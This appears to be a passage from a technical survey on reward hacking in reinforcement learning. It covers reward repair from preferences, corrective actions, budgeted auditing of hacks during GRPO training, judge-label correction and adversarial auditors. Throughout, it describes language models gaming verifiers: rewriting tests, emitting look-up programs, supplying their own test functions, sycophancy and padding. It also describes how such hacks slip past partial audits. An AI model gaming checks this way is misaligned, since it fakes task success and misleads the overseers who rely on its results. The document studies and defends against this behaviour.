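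| Repair the whole program | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fix one bug (reference) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy rewrites the tests. A person compares this with fixing one bug and prefers the bug fix. Suppose the fitting continues until the bug fix scores 2 points higher, which corresponds to an 88% probability that it is preferred. PBRR leaves the bug fix at 5 and lowers rewriting the tests from 10 to 3. Repairing the whole program now has the highest score, so one comparison has restored the right policy, even though nobody compared repairing the whole program with anything.

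With L_pref alone, training would push the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. This would satisfy the same comparison, but the bug fix would end with a score of 8.5, and the new policy would copy the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this in one experiment, where the ordinary loss overvalued the reference policy's actions and the agent stopped exploring.

They also prove that the saving can be large. In a one-step problem of this kind with n options, comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average before one involves the hack. With 100 options, that is 50 comparisons instead of one.

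The same example shows how PBRR can stop too early. The agent could also have a fifth option, replacing a faulty library, with a true reward of 12 but a proxy score of 4. After the reward is first corrected, the agent repairs the whole program, and the person prefers this to fixing one bug. The original proxy also gives it a higher score, so L⁺ discourages any further change to the reward. The agent keeps getting a true reward of 8 and never tries replacing the library, which would get 12. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a failure case with this structure.

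### How well the repair worked, and how many comparisons it took

PBRR's four test tasks are simulations based on those that Pan and colleagues used to study reward hacking. In the traffic task, the proxy is again the average speed. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, so the policy trained on it keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low. The insulin dosing proxy favors low treatment costs over the patient's health. In the last task, an agent on a small grid should water tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes them all look watered.

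This study used many comparisons. Each round had 361 in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At a minute per comparison, a person would need more than 100 hours for one round of the pandemic task. The experiments avoided this labor by simulating every answer from the true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise.

The experiments compared PBRR with several alternatives. One learned a reward from scratch, as Christiano and colleagues did. Another learned a correction to the proxy with the ordinary loss and without comparisons against the reference policy. Others kept the trained policy close to the reference policy, using the original proxy, a corrected proxy or a newly learned reward. After two rounds, PBRR scored substantially higher than all of them on the true reward, except in the traffic task, where it tied with learning from scratch. By the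 end, it matched or beat every alternative in every task and surpassed the reference policy in all four. Later runs with more random seeds supported this ranking, again with no clear winner in the traffic task.

The tomato task shows why the other methods struggled. The agent that learned from scratch saw many comparisons in which the run with more visits to tomatoes was preferred. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned to reward entering any tomato square, so it kept circling a single tomato. The agent that corrected the proxy with the ordinary loss compared only its own runs, all of which headed for the sprinkler. It learned to value the tomatoes on the way there but never saw the rest. Some alternatives eventually matched PBRR, but their scores rose and fell from round to round, so a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

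The way the team chose settings, such as the size of the neural networks, favoured the learning methods in general. The team used comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer with a real problem would not have.

### What the regret bound covers

The paper also proves a bound on PBRR's regret, which here means how far the policies that it runs for comparison fall short of the best policy, added up over T rounds. For a run with d known features, total regret grows no faster than

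C₁ × d × √T,

leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the size of the rewards. The average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, and a hundred times as many rounds cut its upper limit to a tenth.

This bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, that the features and weights are limited in size, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires extra exploration. Before each round, the algorithm checks whether comparing the current policy with the reference would be nearly as informative as the best comparison available. If not, it compares the two policies it can learn most about, among those that might still be optimal. C₁, which must be at least 1, sets how much less informative the comparison with the reference may be.

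The four main experiments omit this check because it is intractable for complicated rewards, so the bound does not apply to those experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the full algorithm on three tiny random problems with six states each, and regret grew more slowly than √T. Even on these problems, they had to make the theory's margin for uncertainty much smaller, because with the full margin the algorithm would not have ruled out any policy in a practical number of rounds.

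A separate theorem covers the version without extra exploration. Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This requires error-free preferences between all the runs that the two policies can produce, and a fitted reward that agrees with all of those preferences. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

### Correcting actions instead of rewards

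A person watching a run may find it easier to point out a mistake than to judge the whole run. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces ICoPro, a method that uses such corrections. The person sees a short segment of behaviour and can either pick one moment and name a better action or leave the segment uncorrected.

The agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. ICoPro first adjusts these values with a margin loss until the action the person chose beats every other action by a fixed margin. Suppose Q is 4 for braking and 5 for accelerating, and the person chooses braking. With a margin of 1, the loss is (5 + 1) − 4 = 2, and it reaches zero when braking leads by 1. The agent then trains on the proxy reward as usual while keeping the margin loss,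 which spreads the effect of each correction to earlier states. To reduce the number of labels needed, the agent also treats its own recent choices as corrections in unlabelled states.

People or simulated labellers corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the Atari game Boxing, an agent trained only on the proxy reward scored 2, one that only imitated the corrections scored 21, and ICoPro scored about 61, close to the labeller's 66. These Atari results are weak evidence about misspecification because the simulated labellers had themselves learned from the same proxy. The highway-driving tests are more relevant because their proxies differed from the reward behind the labeller's behaviour. With 500 corrections from real people, the ICoPro car crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a car that only imitated the corrections.

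PBRR suits people who can compare runs but not correct actions, such as a passenger who recognises a bad journey without knowing what the driver should have done. ICoPro suits people who can identify a mistake immediately, as a driving instructor can, which is more informative than a judgement on a run of several hundred steps. PBRR produces a corrected reward that designers can inspect and use to train another agent, whereas ICoPro changes the agent's values and leaves the faulty proxy in place. Later training on that proxy without the corrections could bring the old behaviour back.

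Learning a new reward from scratch makes sense when the proxy contains little information, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest. PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when they gave it a random neural network as its proxy.

### Why one correction may not be enough

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that includes only some of the attributes people care about, when all of those attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on it could have raised the proxy. Under further conditions, true utility ends up below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

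For example, suppose a software agent has 100 hours to divide between fixing bugs (x) and writing documentation (y), and the true utility is √x + √y. The agent starts with 36 hours on each, for a utility of 12. The proxy counts only bug fixing, so the agent first puts the 28 spare hours into fixing bugs, which raises utility to 8 + 6 = 14, very near the maximum of 14.1. It then moves hours from documentation to bug fixing until x = 100 and y = 0, and utility falls to 10 while the proxy keeps rising.

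The designers could switch the reward to documentation at the peak. If they check again after the agent has moved 10 hours to documentation, utility is still about 14.1. If they wait until it has moved 50, utility falls to 13.0, and if they never return, the agent abandons bug fixing and utility again falls to 10. Repeated updates can keep an incomplete proxy useful, but they must be fast relative to the optimisation. Adding documentation to the proxy permanently would solve the problem only if nothing else were missing, since the theorem applies to any proxy of this type that omits at least one attribute.

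Rewards learned from feedback have a related weakness, called *overoptimisation*. A policy trained on such a reward at first improves on the true reward, then gets worse as it exploits the learned reward's remaining errors. Repeated rounds of feedback can help because each round covers the newest policy, but they provide no evidence about behaviour that appears after the last round.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than in any repair round. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which amounts to treating the repaired reward as valid only up to the amount of optimisation already tested.

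### When the assumptions behind repair fail

A modest amount of feedback can repair a proxy only if the proxy has few errors. Even a few small errors can do great damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse an agent that passes through an intermediate state on its way to a goal with a large reward M. After each visit to the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except at the intermediate state, where it gives a reward of M/20. If M is 100 and each trip to the goal takes 1,000 steps, going to the goal earns an average of 0.1 per step, while waiting at the intermediate state earns 5, so the best policy for the proxy never goes to the goal. One correction would repair this reward, but designers can't safely ignore small errors, because the size of an error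 doesn't show how much it matters.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also expect most errors to be over-rewards, which account for most entries in a well-known list of reward-hacking cases. Such lists probably overstate the share, because an agent that exploits a bug is easier to notice than a mediocre one that overlooks a good option the proxy undervalues. The team also tested PBRR on proxies meant to be too low. In the tomato task, they penalised three of the nine tomato squares, and PBRR still came close to the best possible score but needed more comparisons. It also took only one round to repair a traffic reward that lacked its speed term. The pandemic test is less convincing. It made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller, which can only raise the proxy above the true reward, so by the team's own definition that proxy was too high.

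The reference policy has to expose errors in the reward. It apparently doesn't need to perform well, since a randomly initialised reference worked about as well as the standard ones. The team concludes that coverage matters more than quality. But a comparison can only reveal a fault that occurs in one of the runs, so it will usually miss rare faults. Someone also has to run the faulty policy, and perhaps a random one, to make the comparison. This is harmless in a simulator, but nobody could do it with patients receiving real insulin.

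Finally, people must be able to recognise the better outcome. PBRR's simulated judges saw everything that affected the true reward and made only random mistakes. Performance in the tomato task fell when the noise was doubled, a change that would cut a judge's accuracy on a given pair from 90% to 75%, for example. Real judges may also choose differently from how the model assumes. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people comparing short clips respond less to the reward collected in a clip than to how far its actions fall short of the best ones. PBRR avoided this problem in most tasks by comparing complete runs, but these are harder to judge. A pandemic run has 192 steps, and even after the insulin runs were split into thirds, each part had 1,920.

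More comparisons can average out random mistakes but not consistent ones. If people can't see the soil and so prefer the run in which the tomatoes look watered, their answers will agree with the proxy, and PBRR's L⁺ will preserve the error that needs correcting.

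## How should a limited number of true checks be spent while a model trains?

When designers repair a reward between training runs, the policy can exploit the faulty version until the next round of feedback. Designers can also audit outputs during training and use the results in the next update. Suppose the coding model writes 256 programs at each step and the designers can audit about 40 of them. They have to decide which programs to audit and how strongly to adjust training when an audit finds a hack.

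### When hacks gain ground

Moya and colleagues divide all outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. The verifier's reward depends only on the sum p_G + p_H, so which of the two training favours depends on how they share the model's parameters. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of log p_G, log p_H and log p_N. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that group's probability fastest. In an idealised version of training without noise, the hacks' share q of the accepted outputs grows exactly when

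(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when a change that favours correct programs over rejected ones favours hacks even more. For example, learning to copy values accurately from the problem description might help the coding model write proper solutions but help it even more with look-up programs. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative, and its factor q produces the feedback loop described in the opening section. When leakage is negative, it opposes the hack bias.

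The simplest model has one output of each kind, each controlled by its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so hacks spread only if they already make up more than half of the accepted outputs. The coding model in the opening section began with q = 0.2, so by this rule its hacks should have declined, but they spread. A real network can behave differently because correct programs and hacks share most of its parameters, so what it learns from one can carry over to the other.

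Moya and colleagues tested this in *contextual bandits*, one-step problems where the system sees a situation and chooses a single action. When hacks made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start, correctness improved along with the verifier's reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. The reward rose in all three cases, so a designer watching only the reward would have missed the declines.

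### Projected audit correction

Computing leakage or hack bias requires knowing which accepted outputs are hacks. The verifier's record doesn't contain this information, so Moya and colleagues add audits. Lowering the probability of the hacks an audit finds can also lower the probability of correct outputs, because both depend on shared parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first increases correct programs at a rate of 0.6 and hacks at a rate of 0.4. Raising the second increases hacks at a rate of 0.5 and reduces correct programs at the same rate. The verifier's reward is indifferent to the second parameter, so ordinary training raises only the first. An audit correction of strength λ adds −λ times the gradient of the hack probability. *Projected audit correction* first removes the part of this correction that would change the verifier's reward, which leaves only the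 change to the second parameter. With λ = 2, the instantaneous rates of change are:

| Update | Hacks | Correct programs | All accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | +0.40 | +0.60 | +1.00 |
| With the plain audit correction | −0.42 | +0.62 | +0.20 |
| With the projected correction | −0.10 | +1.10 | +1.00 |

The plain correction reduces hacks faster, but mostly by making the model produce more rejected programs. The projected correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows, so every hack it removes is replaced by a correct program. This assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct program. Otherwise, the verifier's reward could stay the same while the model stopped writing correct programs that the verifier rejects.

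Hacks decline only if the correction is strong enough. If g is the gradient of the verifier's reward, h is the gradient of the hack probability and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g, the condition is

λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g.

The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training increases hacks. In the example, 0.25λ must exceed 0.4, so λ must exceed 1.6. If h⊥ were zero, no value of λ would help, because any update that discouraged hacks would also lower verifier reward.

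The theorem also requires the audits to cover every hack the policy produces. Partial coverage can work if the audited hacks are similar enough to the others that training against them also discourages the others. This similarity must persist as the policy changes during training. Under stronger conditions, the share of hacks falls exponentially towards a residual level, which is lower when the correction is stronger.

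The language-model experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier. The team first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With projected correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it audited a random quarter of them. The experiment used five random seeds.

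This is a striking result for a quarter of the audits, but the task has one simple hack that looks much the same in every prompt. When Li and colleagues applied the original correction to a model six times as large and updated all of its parameters, the policy collapsed within one step. They had to adapt the projection to the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes), and the original guarantees do not cover the adapted version.

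### How group-relative training reacts to one hack

Both teams trained their language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

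Suppose the coding model writes 16 programs for one problem. If one passes the visible tests, the average reward is 1/16, and the passing program is 15/16 above it. The standard deviation is 1/4, so the advantage is 3.75. In general, if k of K programs pass, each passing program has an advantage of

√[(K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)].

An uncaught hack receives the same advantage as any other passing program. For a group of 16, the figures are:

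| Programs that pass | Advantage of each | Sum over passing programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A hack that passes alone is therefore reinforced 15 times as strongly as one that passes alongside 14 other programs. If all the passing programs are hacks, a group with eight passes contains more misplaced reinforcement in total than a group with one. But checking it takes eight audits instead of one, so each audit removes less.

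### What reward should a caught hack receive?

The natural choice is to give a caught hack the same reward as any other failed program, but this can stop a group from encouraging hacks without discouraging them. Suppose four of the 16 programs are hacks and the other twelve fail the visible tests. Before any audit, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failed program −0.56. If the designers catch all four hacks and set their rewards to zero, all 16 programs have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

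Meanwhile, hacks in unaudited groups still receive their positive advantages. The overall push can therefore still favour hacking, even though every audit worked.

Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a *reflected penalty*. If a passing program receives reward a and a failing one receives b, a caught hack receives 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is −1. The advantages in the example become −1.68 for each hack and +0.56 for each failed program, the same sizes as before with the signs reversed. The reversal is exact when every passing program in the group is a hack and all the other programs receive b. In a group that also contains correct programs, even the ordinary failure reward gives a caught hack a negative advantage, because the hack scores below them.

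The choice between the ordinary failure reward and the reflected penalty made a large difference in training. In one comparison on programming problems, Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. With the ordinary failure reward, 46.4% of outputs in the last ten steps were hacks, slightly more than when they audited eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, only 0.04% were hacks. Even auditing every passing program did not reliably remove hacking under the ordinary failure reward. Three such runs had late hack rates of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%.

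### Which outputs should be audited?

Li and colleagues recommend *low-pass budgeted auditing*, which sorts the groups by the number of programs that pass and starts with the fewest. It audits every passing program in a group before moving on. For example, if the budget is 40 audits and the first six groups contain 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 passing programs, those groups use 34 audits. If the next group also has 12, the method audits the whole group with probability 6/12, so it uses an average of exactly 40 audits.

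To compare designs, Li and colleagues add up the average advantage that hacks receive in each group. Training currently pushes towards hacking if the total is positive and away from it if the total is negative. They prove that their order gives the lowest expected total among methods that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof requires that the value of auditing a group does not increase with its number of passes, which would be false if hacks were concentrated in groups where almost everything passes.

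The team tested the method in two settings where hacking had already begun. In one, Qwen3-4B solved LeetCode programming problems and could cheat by supplying its own test function. About 24% of its outputs were hacks at the start, and the team audited a third of the passing programs. The other was the arithmetic game that Khalifa and colleagues created, Countdown-Code, which the team used to train Qwen2.5-3B. There the starting hack rate was about 25% and the audit budget 28%. Each run lasted 40 steps, and the team fixed its comparisons and decision rules in advance. With the reflected penalty throughout, the hack rates over the last ten steps were:

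| Which passing outputs were audited | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% (1 run) | not reported |
| Single outputs at random | 46–56% (3 seeds) | not reported |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% (3 seeds) | 50% (1 seed) |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | near 0 (3 seeds) | below 1% (3 seeds) |

On LeetCode, random audits achieved little even though they used about twice as many labels as low-pass audits. The budget was a share of passing programs, so low-pass auditing used fewer labels as hacks disappeared. Even in the first five steps, 55–63% of low-pass audits found hacks, compared with 44–46% of audits of random groups. This makes sense if low-pass groups tend to come from hard problems, where a pass is more likely to be a hack.

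The difference carried over to problems outside the training set. In LeetCode, 49–62% of answers to held-out problems were hacks after random group audits, compared with at most 0.3% after low-pass audits. Removing the hacks made the verifier's reward more accurate, but there was no detectable difference in the share of correct answers. In Countdown-Code, however, low-pass auditing improved held-out accuracy by 5.3 percentage points over random group audits in the one seed where they were compared.

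Suppressing hacking required a minimum amount of auditing. In LeetCode, auditing a fifth of passing programs suppressed hacking in both seeds, but auditing a tenth left hack rates of 40% and 45% late in training. Making the penalty several times heavier at the lower audit rate reduced hacking only temporarily. The hack rate fell to about 2% midway through the run, then rose to 10% by the end and above 40% when training continued.

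These failures are partly predictable. Li and colleagues calculated the total push on hacks from a fixed sample of outputs at the start of each run. Its sign correctly predicted whether hacking would persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of 16 predictions recorded beforehand. The size of the push was less informative. A rule that audited parts of groups had a more negative total than low-pass auditing but trained worse. In a pilot that started from a later checkpoint, its late hack rate was 48%, compared with 31% for low-pass auditing.

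Auditing by pass count can also lose its advantage if the penalty for caught hacks is too weak. When caught hacks received only the ordinary failure reward, hacking spread to groups where most programs passed. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and low-pass groups then contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

### Why an unbiased correction can train worse

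Low-pass auditing skips many groups by design, so its average update differs from that of a full audit. *Inverse-propensity weighting* avoids this bias. The designers audit each passing output with a known probability and divide the resulting correction by that probability. If they audit a quarter of the outputs, they count each correction four times to account for the outputs they did not audit.

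In Countdown-Code, a passing output gets a reward of 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8, so a full audit would lower a hack's reward by 2. If the audit probability is 0.28, a caught hack's reward falls by 2/0.28, to −5.94, while an uncaught hack still gets 1.2. A hack's average reward is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, the same as under a full audit.

This equality holds if GRPO only subtracts the group's average reward, but not if it also divides by the standard deviation. Consider a group of four hacks and four failed outputs in which an audit catches one hack. The caught hack's reward of −5.94 is so extreme that it dominates both the average and the standard deviation. Its advantage is −2.42, but the three uncaught hacks each get +0.59, more than the +0.17 for each failed output. In the one Countdown-Code run that combined this weighting with division by the standard deviation,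 19% of outputs were still hacks at the end. Without the division, the hack rate stayed below 1% in all three seeds.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, describe a way to keep the division. As Li and colleagues explain it, the method computes a group's advantages with and without the audit results, and then divides the difference by the group's audit probability. The average is again what a full audit would give. Take the group of 16 programs with four hacks, whose advantages would change from +1.68 to −1.68 under a full audit. If the designers audit the group with probability 1/4, a hack's corrected advantage is

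1.68 + 4 × (−1.68 − 1.68) ≈ −11.7

when they audit it and +1.68 when they do not. The average is −1.68, as intended. But three times in four the update encourages the hacks, and the fourth time it discourages them seven times as strongly.

Such noise can matter even though the average is right. Common optimisers rescale updates and limit their size, so one large correction need not cancel several smaller pushes in the opposite direction. Each update also changes the policy that writes the next batch. The results for Countdown-Code suggest that the cost can be considerable:

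| Method | Passing outputs audited | Held-out accuracy compared with low-pass auditing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 100% | −2.2 to +2.1 (3 seeds) |
| Inverse-propensity weighting by output | 28% | −6.1 to −11.8 (3 seeds) |
| Group correction, equal audit probabilities | 28% | −8.0 to −11.5 (3 seeds) |
| Group correction, fewer audits of high-pass groups | 28% | −1.2 (1 seed) |

A full audit makes the update that the unbiased methods aim at, and it did about as well as low-pass auditing. The unbiased methods therefore did badly because of the randomness of their estimates and the way the audits were distributed, not because they aimed at the wrong update. Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss. The effect may also depend on the task, because in LeetCode the group correction had about the same held-out accuracy as low-pass auditing. However,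 that comparison could easily have missed a difference, because accuracy there had barely moved even when hacking was widespread.

Sakib and colleagues recommend auditing groups that have more passes, the opposite of low-pass auditing. They studied a fixed collection of attempts by software-engineering agents, without training a model, and asked how to estimate the training signal from the full test suites with as little variance as possible. A group with more passes has more verdicts that a full suite could overturn, which may be why skipping it adds more uncertainty. Li and colleagues instead want each audit to remove as much encouragement for hacking as possible, even if the resulting estimate is biased.

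Which groups to prefer depends on where the verifier's errors are, as well as on the aim. For the last row of the table, Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities that would reduce variance in their own setting, and these probabilities fell as the number of passes rose. To choose them, they checked 5,250 passing outputs, more than three times the 1,498 audits in the training budget.

### Combining a few true labels with many cheap ones

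Designers can give true labels to a small random sample of outputs, rather than choosing which ones to audit, and let a judge label the rest. Prediction-powered inference uses the true labels to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it, and other researchers have applied the same correction to training gradients. The correction is unbiased but noisy when there are few true labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by leaving in some of the judge's bias.

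At each step, their method computes three gradients. One uses the true labels on the small set, another uses the judge's labels on that same set, and the third uses the judge's labels on the large set. The method combines them as

(1 − a − b) × (judge, small set) + a × (truth, small set) + b × (judge, large set).

With a = 1, the combination is unbiased. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model trains on the judge alone. In general, a share 1 − a of the judge's bias remains. If B is the size of that bias, n is the number of true labels in the batch, and S is the variance in the true gradients that the judge's labels cannot predict, the best choice with unlimited judge labels is

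a = B²/(B² + S/n).

For example, suppose S = 1, B = 0.1 and there are 25 true labels. Then a = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so the method keeps 80% of the judge's bias. The expected squared error is 0.008, a fifth of the lowest error an unbiased combination can achieve. With 400 true labels, a rises to 0.8 because there is enough evidence to correct most of the bias. In practice B and S are unknown, so the method estimates them or adjusts a and b during training.

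In the main experiments, Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 human comparisons, but replaced most of the human labels with judge labels. When 1% of the comparisons kept their human labels and the simulated judge was wrong on 20% of the rest, the new method predicted held-out preferences with 77% accuracy. The unbiased method reached 70%, and training on the human labels alone reached 64%. In a GRPO experiment on school mathematics, with true rewards for 5% of problems, the model trained with the new method solved 72.1% of held-out problems, about 1.5 to 2 points more than with the unbiased method.

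These results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the simulated judge made its mistakes at random and a policy can't learn to exploit a mistake that has no pattern. Tests with real judges are more relevant, because their errors clustered around particular styles of response. ABC-Align again had the best accuracy, by three to seven points. However, it scored five points above training on human labels alone even when the judge was an untrained network that agreed with people half the time. Such a judge's labels contain no information about preferences, so some of the benefit probably comes from the method's effect on optimisation.

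This approach can also work against the search for hacks. A rare hack barely changes the judge's average bias, so B is small and the method relies more on the judge. If the policy then learns the hack, the bias grows. The GRPO version recalculates a and b from new outputs at every step and could adjust to that growth, but only after the hack appears among the truly labelled outputs.

### Training a model to find the reward's errors

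An auditor who waits for hacks to appear during training sees only those the policy has already found. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a language model, the Hacker, to look for hacks in advance. The Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by a second network, the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

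The Auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. Its genuine examples are responses that people preferred in the original comparison data, and task-specific measures of the true objective confirm them. For exploits, the method selects Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response but differ from the rejected response in an unusual direction, based on a comparison of the reward model's activations for the preferred and rejected responses. The method does not check each selected response against the true objective, so the Auditor's training labels are partly guesses.

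Ordinary training then uses the Auditor to reduce suspicious rewards:

adjusted reward = R̂ × A^γ.

Here A is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and γ controls how severely the reward is reduced. Among high-scoring responses, the average A was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a proxy reward of 0.9 would fall to about 0.71 when A is 0.89 and to 0.04 when A is 0.21. The formula requires non-negative rewards, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would increase it.

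The team tested three kinds of hacking: agreeing with users who are wrong (*sycophancy*), padding answers, and gaming code tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
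| Held-out coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy and length, but test gaming was still nearly five times its initial rate. Another version retrained the reward model on the Hacker's examples and used no Auditor during later training. It left sycophancy at 43.1% and test gaming at 32.3%, so both the examples and the Auditor's continuing check seem to help.

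An Auditor also has to detect hacks unlike those it was trained on. Detection transferred fairly well between sycophancy and padding, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but much less well between either of these and code gaming, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62. The Auditor does not change during the final stage of training, so it could go out of date, as the word-frequency detector that Jiang and colleagues tested did. Beigi and colleagues expect training against an evasive Hacker to protect the Auditor from this, and their results support that expectation for the kinds of hack they tested. They acknowledge that the method can miss faults in the preference data and exploits that follow the usual preference direction.

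### What the audits must be able to see

All of these methods need a trusted source of truth. Moya and colleagues assume that every audit gives the right verdict. Li and colleagues assume the same of their stronger verifier, but they warn that training would push the policy towards any faults that the verifier misses. Suppose the full test suite catches look-up programs but misses programs that fail only on very large inputs. If only the look-up programs were penalised, the other faulty programs would still pass both checks, and more audits with the same suite would not catch them. In both of Li and colleagues' settings, the stronger check was also easy enough to run on everything, so the experiments do not test an audit that is hard to run or often mistaken. Frankel and colleagues also treat their small set of labels as the truth, so any error shared by the human labellers would become part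 of the target.

Methods that audit a policy's own outputs also need hacks to be common enough to find. Moya and colleagues' language model began with hacks in 30% of its training examples, and Li and colleagues began when about a quarter of outputs were hacks. If only one passing program in 10,000 were a hack, 40 random audits per step would find one every 250 steps on average. Weighting that discovery more heavily would make the estimate correct on average, but almost no update would contain information about the hack.

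Low-pass auditing might find some rare hacks sooner. When a hack is the only passing answer to a hard problem, GRPO reinforces it most strongly, and low-pass auditing checks its group among the first. But a rare fault can also appear in a program for an easy problem, alongside 15 correct ones. All 16 programs then pass and have an advantage of zero, so without an audit, training on that group does not discourage the fault, and low-pass auditing checks that group last.

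## What should an agent do when it can see its reward only in some situations?

In the auditing methods described so far, designers chose which outputs to check, but an agent can also choose them itself. A coding agent might be able to request a full test run of a program it has just written, or pick up work in a project where an expert reviews every change. It then has to weigh what it gives up to see its true reward against what it could do with the information.

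### Paying to see a reward

In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent sees the reward for an action only if it makes a query, and each query has a cost, c. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) defines the agent's goal as its total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see, minus the total cost of its queries. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which two treatments cost little, but doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient's outcome. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't account for that price.

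Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A always earns 0.6. Action B also earns the same amount every time, but that amount is either 1 or 0, with equal odds. An agent that never looks should choose A, since B earns 0.5 on average. If the agent tries B once and pays to see the result, it gives up 0.1 + c in that round. Half the time it finds that B earns 1, and it then gains an extra 0.4 in every later round. With n rounds in total, looking is worthwhile if

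0.2 × (n − 1) > 0.1 + c.

This takes at least 5 rounds at a cost of 0.5 and at least 27 at a cost of 5. The left side shrinks as fewer rounds remain, so the agent should make any worthwhile observations early. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy in one-step problems is to query for a while and then stop for good. This assumes that the rewards never change. If they change after the agent stops querying, it cannot detect this.

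Random rewards make the decision harder, because one observation rarely changes which action looks best. Suppose A has succeeded in 8 of 10 observed attempts and B in 6 of 10. One more success would not put B ahead, so an agent that considers only the next observation would see no reason to make it. B would need ten successes in a row to draw level. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule based on this number, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent keeps observing while the cost of that many observations is less than a tuning constant times the loss it expects from committing to the action that currently looks best. Suppose the constant is 1, each observation costs 2, and the expected loss is 0.03 per round. With 1,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 30 and ten observations cost 20, so the agent keeps observing. With 500 left, the expected loss is only 15, so it commits.

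Regret also grows faster when each observation carries a penalty c. Telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. An agent that sees rewards without a penalty loses Δ each time it tries the worse action, or about 1/Δ in all. With the penalty, an agent loses c per observation however small Δ is, or about c/Δ² in all. Either agent could instead ignore the difference and lose up to nΔ over n rounds. For each agent, the worst Δ is the one at which learning the difference and ignoring it lose the same amount. Regret then grows like n^(1/2) without the penalty and n^(2/3) with it. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against 10,000 over a million rounds.

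In longer tasks, the agent must also decide which rewards to observe. Schulze and Evans describe a path on which several forced steps lead to a fork. Rewards on the forced steps can't affect any decision, so the agent should query rewards only at the fork. If the fork comes first, all the rewards along both branches matter to the choice.

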